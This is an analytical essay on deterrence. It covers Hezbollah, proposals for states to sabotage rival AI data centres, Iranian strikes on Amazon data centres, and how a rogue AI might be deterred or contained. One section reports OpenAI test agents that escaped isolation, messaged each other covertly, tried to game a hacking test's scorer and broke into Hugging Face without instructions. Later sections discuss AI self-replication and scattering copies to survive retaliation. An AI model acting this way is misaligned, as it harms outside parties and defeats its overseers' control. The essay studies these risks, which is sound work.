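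The remaining explanation is loyalty to Iran. Hezbollah's leaders had called the killing of Khamenei a red line. They also feared that a defeated Iran would stop paying them, so their loyalty is hard to separate from self-interest. Either motive would make joining the war more valuable to Hezbollah, regardless of what happens to Lebanese villages.

The timing supports this last explanation, since Hezbollah put up with Israeli strikes on its members for 15 months, then fired within days of the attack on Iran. The anonymous source claimed that Hezbollah had decided to fight months earlier and was waiting for an opportunity, but a group accused of serving foreigners would want people to believe that. Most likely, Iran determined when Hezbollah attacked, and the lack of a believable Israeli promise explains why the losses Hezbollah expected did not stop it. In 2023, by contrast, Hezbollah still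 had a great deal to lose and could probably have kept it by staying out, but it misjudged how Israel would respond.

### What dispersal does to a hostage

Hezbollah fought better in March 2026 than its enemies had expected. For *How Hezbollah rebuilt while its enemies declared it dead*, Chamseddine interviewed four people familiar with the recovery, who said the work began the day after the 2024 ceasefire. Commanders largely abandoned their communications networks, which Israel had penetrated, and went back to couriers and handwritten notes. They also split the force into small, partly independent units that follow general plans for different situations and need few direct orders.

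These sources had an interest in making Hezbollah look resilient. But Mizrahi, writing for an Israeli institute, also describes how its elite Radwan force shifted to small mobile groups, and estimates that Hezbollah had 20,000 to 25,000 rockets and missiles when the war began.

Dispersal protects Hezbollah's fighters but not the people Eisenkot threatened. A commander can move his men out of a village at night, but the houses, clinics and most of the voters stay. In this respect, Hezbollah is still much easier to threaten than al-Qaeda was. Dispersal may also make the situation slightly more stable, because units that Israel cannot find have less reason to fire their rockets early for fear of losing them.

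Deterrence could weaken if Hezbollah's leaders come to depend less on the people and property still exposed to attack. The Belfer Center paper predicts that Hezbollah will retreat from national politics into a secretive Shiite network that treats the Lebanese state as an enemy. It would then care less about Lebanon's airport or power stations, though it would still need Shiite recruits and money. Israel's continued presence in southern Lebanon gives it a popular reason to keep fighting.

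The change has undermined Siboni's advice to hit the Lebanese state. In 2008 Hezbollah was gaining power in the government, so damaging the state also hurt Hezbollah. By 2026 the government was trying to disarm Hezbollah, and bombing power stations would have hurt the group's opponents. Mizrahi therefore recommends that Israel spare civilian infrastructure and the Lebanese army.

A truce is also harder to arrange when the government that signs it does not command the fighters. In June 2026 Israel and Lebanon agreed to renew a ceasefire if Hezbollah stopped its attacks (CBS News, *Israel and Lebanon agree to renew ceasefire if Hezbollah cuts off attacks*), but Hezbollah rejected the deal on 4 June. Later that month a fragile ceasefire was holding in the south while Hezbollah regrouped (Ben Kimon, *Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire*, 2026). By September Israel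 and Hezbollah were fighting daily over a single hill, Israel with shelling and airstrikes and Hezbollah with drones (PBS News, *Months after ceasefire, Israel and Hezbollah battle over a strategic hill*, 2026).

Even if Qassem accepted a truce, he would have to pass the order through couriers to units trained to act without him. Some might keep firing for a while, and Israel could not easily tell whether they had missed the order or he had never sent it. If Israel then bombed a village, the people there would learn that their leader's restraint did not protect them.

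## Data centres as targets between rival states

A state can threaten the government or company that owns an AI system, because the system runs on chips in large buildings that cannot move and the owner has plenty of other property within reach of a missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can therefore restrain each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs a research organisation called the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

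### Sabotage before the project is finished

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work. If only one state had it, that state might find every enemy submarine or intercept every missile, and so escape nuclear retaliation. If the state lost control of its AI, every country would be in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think the state can control the AI.

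Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of research would take a year, and a small lead could become a decisive one.

A worried rival would start by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training of a new model, make chips fail more often, or steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres and their power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. The most extreme step would be to attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that missiles will probably be unnecessary.

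They also want states to keep their projects open to attack. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent and propose similar understandings against fortifying data centres. They want inspections too, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. And they advise building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill city dwellers.

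### Denying the gain or holding a hostage

Most of this is deterrence by denial, since destroying an AI project takes away the gains the state hoped for. The project cannot also serve as the hostage, because a state that complies has to give it up. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes and tries to answer a passage in which Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state would lose "essentially the same" by halting as by being attacked. In the formula from the first section, p0 is then about as high as p1, so the threat adds no deterrence through L, however much the state values the project.

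The threat can still work by lowering g. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000 and would have to spend 150 on the project:

- If sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, the expected gain is 500 − 150 = 350, and the government goes ahead.
- If the chance is 90 percent, the expected gain is 100 − 150 = −50. The government gives up, and its rival has not needed a hostage.
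- If the chance is 80 percent, the expected gain is 50. The rival must now threaten something else as well. If that is worth 200 to the government, going ahead must raise the chance of losing it by more than 25 percentage points.

Denial becomes harder once the government has spent the 150, because even a 90 percent chance of sabotage then leaves an expected gain of 100. This is one reason to draw the line early. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends drawing it at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres, mainly because rivals could monitor those more easily than research.

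The essay also doubts that denial can be strong enough. If leaders believe that winning means permanent security and losing means subjugation, the prospect of delay will not deter them. A rival would then have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is deterrence by punishment and much more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and only the top of their escalation ladder clearly involves hostages.

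An attacker may not be able to lower g without also damaging the wider economy, because a data centre that trains a new model may also process payments or store hospital records. McNamara's planners counted Soviet factories because they wanted to threaten that kind of economic loss. But the civilian services become a hostage only if the attacker would spare them in return for restraint. Inspections could make such a bargain possible, since a government that proved it was not attempting an intelligence recursion could expect to keep its ordinary data centres.

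For those who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recommends moving data centres away from cities, because sabotage would then kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. Fewer deaths would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but would also make an attack easier to order, even on weak evidence.

### Can rivals reach the project, see it and stop it?

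Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government could hide its data centres, bury them, or spread a model's training over many sites. If a rival destroyed one site, the developer could rebuild it or move the work elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The original proposal estimates that burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would have to choose its size years in advance, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

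New projects suggest that computing power will stay concentrated for now. One complex planned in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is meant to draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and OpenAI was expected to use a fifth of that. A complex that size is impossible to hide. However, a large company has many sites. Amazon committed about $18 billion to data centres in Louisiana alone in 2026, and it has now announced three campuses there. An attacker could easily hit one site, but hitting enough to stop a determined developer would require a campaign much closer to a war.

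Cyberattacks may not do enough damage either. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. In the war games the essay's author has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. The author admits that this is a small sample, and war games mostly reflect what the players and organisers already believe.

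Knowing when to attack is harder still. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the research inside it. AI also improves in small steps, so no single step clearly justifies a missile strike, and even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the line for attacking. MIRI's essay warns that this stage might be over too quickly for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, it would last months to years.

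They add that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has used one to take down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to. Vagueness also has a drawback, because a government that doesn't know which research will provoke an attack can't be sure that holding back will prevent one.

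Inspections would help, but the plan for getting them is circular, according to MIRI's essay. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspectors, yet without inspectors a rival can't tell when to carry out the threat. The rival would instead have to hold hostage something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or other industry.

Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback argument is that MAIM doesn't have to stop anyone permanently. Even a government that carried on would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its rivals would learn how determined it was. Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would do enough sabotage to delay American AI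 by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined chance is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but a plan that depends on three things happening can easily fail even if each is more likely than not.

### What the saboteur has to fear

A state that sabotages a rival's data centres could expose its own cities to retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders took that threat seriously, their cities would be hostages protecting American data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats escalation as a serious danger of MAIM, but points out that an unrestrained race raises the same danger.

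Whether Chinese leaders would attack anyway depends partly on what they expect to happen if they don't. If they think the United States will crush them once it has superintelligence, holding back would not make them much safer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) therefore suggest that the United States try to make a credible promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja had written that states "cannot trust" such a promise.

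The promise would have to hold even after the balance of power had changed. A penalty that restrains the United States today might seem trivial to a country with overwhelming military power, and the leaders who made the promise might no longer be in office. Patell and Guest admit that no easy measure would reassure a rival that was certain of being overpowered. They are more hopeful about a rival that only fears being overpowered, because a modest reassurance might be enough to make war look like the worse gamble.

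Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the American AI industry more resilient so that the country can avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, whatever its rivals do. This conflicts with the advice to leave AI projects vulnerable. Protecting a data centre might discourage an attack by making it less likely to succeed, or provoke an earlier one by making rivals suspect that the owner has something to hide.

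### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran has since shown that an attacker can put commercial data centres out of action. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). The attacks also interrupted banking and payments. Kahn (2026) observed that data centres have a physical address that a drone can hit.

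Iran hit the Bahrain site again in April, one day after its Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies in the region, as Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported. In July the Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" the centre of Amazon's operation there, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS did not confirm this on its status page.

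In the spring, AWS expected repairs to take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Each zone is a group of data centres that is supposed to fail independently of the others. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, more than AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

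The buildings were out of action for at least half a year, but most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Only data with no copy elsewhere was lost for good. An AI developer would presumably keep several copies of its model weights, so if one data centre were destroyed, it would lose computing power and time but probably not the model.

These were ordinary cloud data centres, though, and Amazon had others it could use. It planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A developer that lost its largest training site might not find enough spare chips, particularly if its rivals were also buying all they could. The Gulf attacks are therefore stronger evidence that an attacker can reach a data centre than that a project would recover quickly from losing one.

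The attacks also show that a data centre can make a poor hostage. The Guard presented the July attack as punishment for Darkhovin, but Amazon does not choose the American air force's targets, and Bahrain and its businesses suffered much of the harm. Iran had also hit the site at least twice before, so Washington had little reason to think that restraint would protect it. On another occasion the Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, which would make the data centres closer to military targets.

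The UAE is considering building data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This would be a natural precaution against Iranian drones, but it is also the kind of fortification that Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to renounce. A rival watching the construction could not easily tell whether it was meant to protect bank records or an attempt to build superintelligence.

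## AI agents running as many copies, and what retaliation could reach

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Each agent was a copy of an AI model working through a long task with tools and little supervision, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them at once. OpenAI has offices, customers and money to lose, but it is harder to say what anyone could have threatened to take from the agents.

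### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spend six days examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw.

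OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed that the automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

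The researchers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and the same AI made errors elsewhere in the investigation.

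OpenAI had no such check in the scorer, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. The imagined check worked as deterrence by denial, because it made the easy cheat look useless. It also pushed the agents towards a far more harmful cheat, much as better guards at American buildings in the Middle East had pushed al-Qaeda towards Kenya and Tanzania.

Some agents explicitly weighed risks against benefits. One dropped a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5 percent of cases and carried perhaps a 20 percent risk of failing its task. Others accepted such risks for the group. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own runs, and told them they had no score left to lose. One coordinator asked for a volunteer willing to accept "permadeath". One recruit concluded "Sacrifice rational"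 after hesitating because it still had a very large budget.

Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen the flag. In the formula from the first section, their chance of losing the score if they held back (p0) was already close to 1, so threatening the score could hardly have restrained them. Their volunteering therefore doesn't show that agents are indifferent to all losses, and it is little evidence of how a copy that still expected to pass would act.

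### Where the consequences fell

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, plus restitution and any profits from the practices. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to make the company change how it works.

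California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the accusation that the company "thwarted" the investigation. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

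If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the fines would come to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court might count many more violations, and having to give up profits or accept court supervision could be a far heavier penalty. The state can at least identify a company to penalize. A company that expects to be penalized for its agents' conduct has a reason to watch them more closely, so penalties can work even if the agents care about nothing the state could threaten.

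The agents were not defendants, but about 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" after the incident. This makes sense as a precaution. As a punishment, it could have deterred the attack only if the agents had expected it, and it did not distinguish between copies that attacked and copies that did not. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but if it ran on that model, its restraint did not keep the model in use.

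The other 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling to the public. Wijk and colleagues used more copies of the same model to read the attackers' records. A government would therefore have to decide whether to punish the single run, the model or the company, depending on which it considers the actor. A human attacker has one body to arrest, but ending one agent's run leaves the same model running elsewhere.

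Ending a run does not necessarily destroy what the agent has learned either. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July by replacing the system that held it. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some of them had found a way to communicate again.

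### When no company is in control

Throughout, OpenAI could still switch its agents off. If a rogue AI acted outside human control and against its developers' intentions, a government might not find anyone it could sue or anyone able to stop the AI.

The government might not know that it was dealing with an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if the attacker was an AI already spread across so many systems. If officials blame the wrong actor, they may carry out a threat against someone who had refrained from attacking.

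*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours, and the ability to plan against an opponent. Goldstein worries that a conflict with such systems would lack the limits that sometimes keep wars between people from becoming total.

He illustrates this with a game in which each side either fights without limits or holds back. Each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 0.4q and fighting without limits is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is more than one half. The payoffs are invented, but any game of this kind has a similar threshold, so each side needs a reason to expect the other to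 hold back.

In human wars, part of the reason to spare the other side's civilians is that each side can respond in kind. When McNamara offered to spare Soviet cities, Moscow could offer to spare American cities in return. Goldstein argues that an AI may have nothing comparable for an enemy to spare. If any copy of a general-purpose system can fight, there may be no AI civilians. There may also be no AI cities, and no AI territory with farms or homes. The computers the AI runs on may be in human cities, so attacking them would kill people.

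The AI's lack of civilians matters less for hostage-taking than this suggests, because a hostage has to be valuable to its owner but does not have to be harmless. The French infantrymen at Verdun were armed, but Germany could still treat them as hostages. A thousand copies that could all fight might serve equally well, provided the AI would change its plans to keep them. Goldstein's point about location is more serious, because an AI running in an ordinary city data centre has a human shield without having to arrange one.

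In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argue more broadly that deterrence needs an adversary who can perceive a threat, weigh its costs and change course. They think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives this depends on. Once it can replicate itself and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, lawsuits and even physical force "may lose effect".

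The argument that AI agents can't be deterred resembles the one made after 2001 about terrorists, who were said to be irrational and impossible to find. In both cases, the claim about rationality is the weaker one. An AI that pursues goals skilfully enough to threaten a state must be able to predict what it will lose by its actions, as the Hugging Face agents did for their test scores. Deterrence could still fail if retaliation can't reach the AI, which depends on how well the AI can spread.

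To be deterred, even an AI within reach would have to believe that holding back would save it. Governments would probably keep hunting a rogue AI whatever it did next, as Washington kept hunting bin Laden, so p0 would be close to p1. A promise to stop the hunt would be hard to believe and dangerous to keep, since the AI might use the time to grow stronger. Goldstein points out that some bargains change who is stronger. An AI that lets people keep a working off-switch as a pledge of good behaviour gives them the means to destroy it later, when they may want more. If people give up the switch as their side of a deal, they may have no way to enforce it.

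### Attacks that would hit people too

Michael Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines how the United States might stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It leaves methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade" the AI as a separate question, so the options it covers belong to what Schelling called brute force. They still matter here because the strength of a threat depends on how well the threatened attack would work.

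The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground to produce an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, so the attack might wreck the electricity grid but leave many data-centre computers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

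The second option is to shut down the internet. The attacker could interfere with the systems that route traffic or look up website names, or cut the cables and exchanges. The main name servers may be the easiest part to attack, because only twelve organisations run them and nine of those have their headquarters in the United States. But an AI could do without website names and use the underlying numerical addresses. Cutting the physical connections would probably be harder, since there are more than 1,000 exchanges and more than 600 undersea cables, active or planned. A shutdown would also harm banks, factories and emergency services while the AI looked for another route.

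The third option is to release specialised AI programs. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer" programs would seek out and delete its copies. Vermeer expects these programs to do less damage to human infrastructure than the other options, but they might fail or themselves escape control.

The first two options fail the last of the five questions about a hostage, because people couldn't carry them out without destroying things they value themselves. Vermeer adds that a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, which might not be the case if the AI had backups and shielded machines. The AI could then use the threat of destroying the electricity grid more effectively than people could.

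The specialised programs do better on that question, but it is harder to promise that they will stop. Vermeer would like the vermin to have a built-in kill switch, but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find it and use it. Without one, a government could still threaten to release the vermin, but nobody could call them off afterwards, so the AI would gain nothing by giving in once they were released.

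### The arithmetic of copies

If a rogue AI runs as several copies, and retaliation has an independent 0.9 chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9 raised to the number of copies. That is about 0.12 for 20 copies and 0.005 for 50. To have a 0.9 chance of destroying all 50, the retaliating side would need a chance of about 0.998 against each copy.

Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, because they may share a software flaw, a stolen password, a cloud company or a power grid. If one missile can destroy a building, fifty copies in five buildings are closer to five targets than to fifty, and the chance of losing all five buildings is 0.59.

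Suppose the copies share a flaw that, in 30 percent of cases, lets the attacker destroy them all at once. In the other 70 percent, the attacker has about an 86 percent chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. Any one copy still faces about a 90 percent chance of destruction, but the chance of losing every copy is now at least 30 percent, however many there are.

| Copies | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance of losing all, with the shared flaw | Average share of copies lost |
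|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 62% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 90% |

Because of the shared flaw, adding copies cannot bring the chance of losing them all below 30 percent. To lower it further, the AI would have to make its copies differ or run them in places with nothing in common. Goldstein suggests that people build AI systems with a wide range of designs, because systems that think differently would find it harder to cooperate against us. But that variety would also make it harder to destroy them all through one weakness.

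The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on the same few things, and they suffered something like a shared failure. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI had picked out as the main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think some outside process probably ended the runs. The next day Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, and several found that the passwords they had been using no longer worked.

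The last column of the table shows that an AI that cares about how much of it is running loses 90 percent on average, regardless of the number of copies or the shared flaw. Such an AI would be in a similar position to a government that had lost nine of its ten largest cities, and would take little comfort from the survival of the tenth.

Under the formula, whether deterrence works depends on whether the AI wants only one copy to survive or as many as possible to keep running. Suppose it values what it could lose at 100 and a forbidden act at 10, and believes that people will leave it alone if it holds back (p0 = 0). If it wants only one copy to survive, then with 20 independent copies the act adds 12 to its expected loss, which is just enough to deter it. With 50 copies the act adds only 0.5, which is too little to deter it, but the shared flaw raises this to 30. If the AI wants as many copies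 running as possible, the expected loss is 90 in every case.

A third AI might care only that its project succeeds, whoever finishes it. The volunteers on the message board sometimes reasoned this way, accepting the end of their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Destroying 49 of 50 copies of such an AI would matter to it only as much as it set back the project. We can't tell what an AI values from the number of copies destroyed, but researchers have begun to test what models value.

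Unlike a city's dead, an AI's lost capacity may be replaceable. Suppose retaliation removes 90 percent of an AI's copies, and the AI replaces them after a year. Over ten years, it loses 9 percent of its running time. At the values above, even if retaliation were certain, the AI would lose 9, slightly less than the 10 it gained. Whether a threat to capacity deters an AI therefore depends on how quickly it could find new computers.

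### Could a model copy itself?

To run copies of itself, a rogue AI would need to obtain its own model weights, find computers that could run them, pay for or steal the computing time, and keep the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in RepliBench, published in April 2025, which Generous and colleagues cite as evidence of the danger. RepliBench covered 20 kinds of task, including renting cloud servers, copying weights out of a protected system and passing a seller's identity checks.

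Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the tests, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. It struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are best read as a minimum. But a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them all in a row. With an 80 percent chance at each of ten steps, it would complete the whole chain about 11 percent of the time.

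Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had tested the whole process in December 2024 in an easier setting, where the AI models didn't have to steal their own weights or get past anyone trying to stop them. The researchers gave two openly available models tools and access to their own files, then told them to make a copy. One model started a separate working copy in half of the trials and the other in 90 percent.

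In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents carried out several of the steps needed for replication against real companies, although the incident was not a replication test. They found working passwords left exposed online. They took control of a computer that another firm's customer was renting and used it as a base for the attack. By 13 July they also had administrator access to the internal OpenAI system that hosted their message board. These steps gave them access and somewhere to run commands, but to run the model itself they would have needed its weights and much more powerful hardware.

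A rogue AI's dependence on that hardware is the best argument that people could reach it. Model weights are easy to copy, but running a large model also takes a lot of fast memory. The Fudan models have about 70 billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such chips just to hold its weights. An AI could spread such a model over dozens of hijacked home computers, but the slow connections between them would make it far less useful.

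Most of these chips sit in data centres, which are hard to hide. The data centres' owners know who is renting the chips and can cut a customer off. Vermeer thinks this gives the defenders an advantage, because they could give their own programs whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for machines. He also thinks that where people can identify specific targets, measures such as cutting power to a group of data centres would be better than a pulse.

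But even when the chips have been found, it may be hard to tell which ones are running copies of the AI. A rogue AI could rent computing time under a false name in a data center that thousands of honest companies also use, and the owner might not notice. If nobody can tell which machines the AI is on, shutting down the data center would also cut off every other customer, and the AI may have another copy in a different country. Smaller models are harder to find because they run on cheaper and more common machines.

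An AI that hides well must run fewer copies. Suppose it can run 1,000 copies in one large data centre, with a 90 percent chance that retaliation destroys them all, or 50 copies on scattered machines, each with a 10 percent chance of destruction. On average, 100 copies would survive in the data centre and 45 on the scattered machines. An AI that needs only one survivor will scatter its copies, because at least one is then almost certain to survive, but an AI that wants the most copies running on average will choose the data centre, even though retaliation can reach it there.

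## Proposals to give AI systems something to lose

A government that can't find an AI's machines, or doesn't know what the AI would mind losing, has nothing to threaten it with. Several writers want to solve this problem in advance by giving AI systems property. A court could then take the property from a system that broke the law and leave it with one that didn't.

### The algorithmic corporation

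Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, present the most detailed plan in *How to Count AIs* (2026). They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", that would be owned by people and run by AI systems. Like any company, it could hold money, buy computing time, sign contracts and be sued.

An A-corp would act through a secret digital key, whereas an ordinary company acts through managers whom a court can identify. Any AI that held the key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts, or issue more limited keys to other AI systems, such as a key for purchases of up to $100. A public registry would list the owners and let a bank check each signature in a fraction of a second. Whatever an AI did with a key would count as the company's own act. The company couldn't blame a rogue subordinate, because the law would not recognise the subordinate.

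*How to Count AIs* opens with a story to show why this might be useful. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and together they connect him to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems no longer exist and nobody can tell which one made the decision. If they had all worked under one A-corp's keys, investigators could have traced the signatures to the A-corp and its owner.

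Punishing an AI agent's owner will often be enough. But owners can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does, and would have little reason to use one if they had to. Arbel and colleagues compare punishing only the owner to a legal system that, when a Walmart employee commits murder, could punish Walmart but not the employee. They want penalties that also interfere with the AI's own plans.

### Anna, Betty and the copies

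A penalty deters only if it falls on whoever made the decision, who is hard to identify when an AI system has copies. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this problem using identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never restrain Betty.

Suppose that both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and will give Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law has to punish both twins to deter them, because neither minds a penalty that leaves the other free to carry on.

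Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Some of the volunteers in the Hugging Face break-in behaved much as Anna would for Betty in the second case. Other copies might each want to finish a task personally, which would make them rivals. An outsider can't tell from the model's name which pair its copies resemble.

A-corps would let the AI systems settle this themselves. Arbel and colleagues start from what they call the resource constraint thesis, that an AI needs resources for any goal, whether it is managing a warehouse or discovering drugs. Above all it needs compute, since it can't run without chips. AI safety researchers have long used similar reasoning to predict that AI systems will try to acquire resources. The same need gives courts leverage, because a court can take away whatever an AI needs. The AI only has to see that it will fail without the money, and it doesn't have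 to be greedy or afraid.

An AI that holds an A-corp's main key therefore has to be careful about sharing it. Suppose one copy of Claude is booking a flight to Istanbul, and another copy wants to book one to Copenhagen instead. If the first copy shares the main key, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and no court will reverse the purchase. The first copy can instead start by letting the second look up taxi prices, then give it more authority as it proves reliable. Only systems that share the keyholder's goals should end up in control.

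Some keyholders will trust the wrong AI. Their companies will waste money, run out of compute and close, while better-organised ones survive. Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to eventually behave like a single agent that tries to avoid losing its assets, and outsiders will not need to know how many AI copies it contains.

The plan accounts for copies of the same AI, since all the copies in a company lose together. But competition rewards companies that hold together and make money, whether or not they obey the law, so an A-corp that steals without getting caught will do very well. Selection through competition also requires many failures, and some could be too serious to learn from.

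### Could the AI keep its property?

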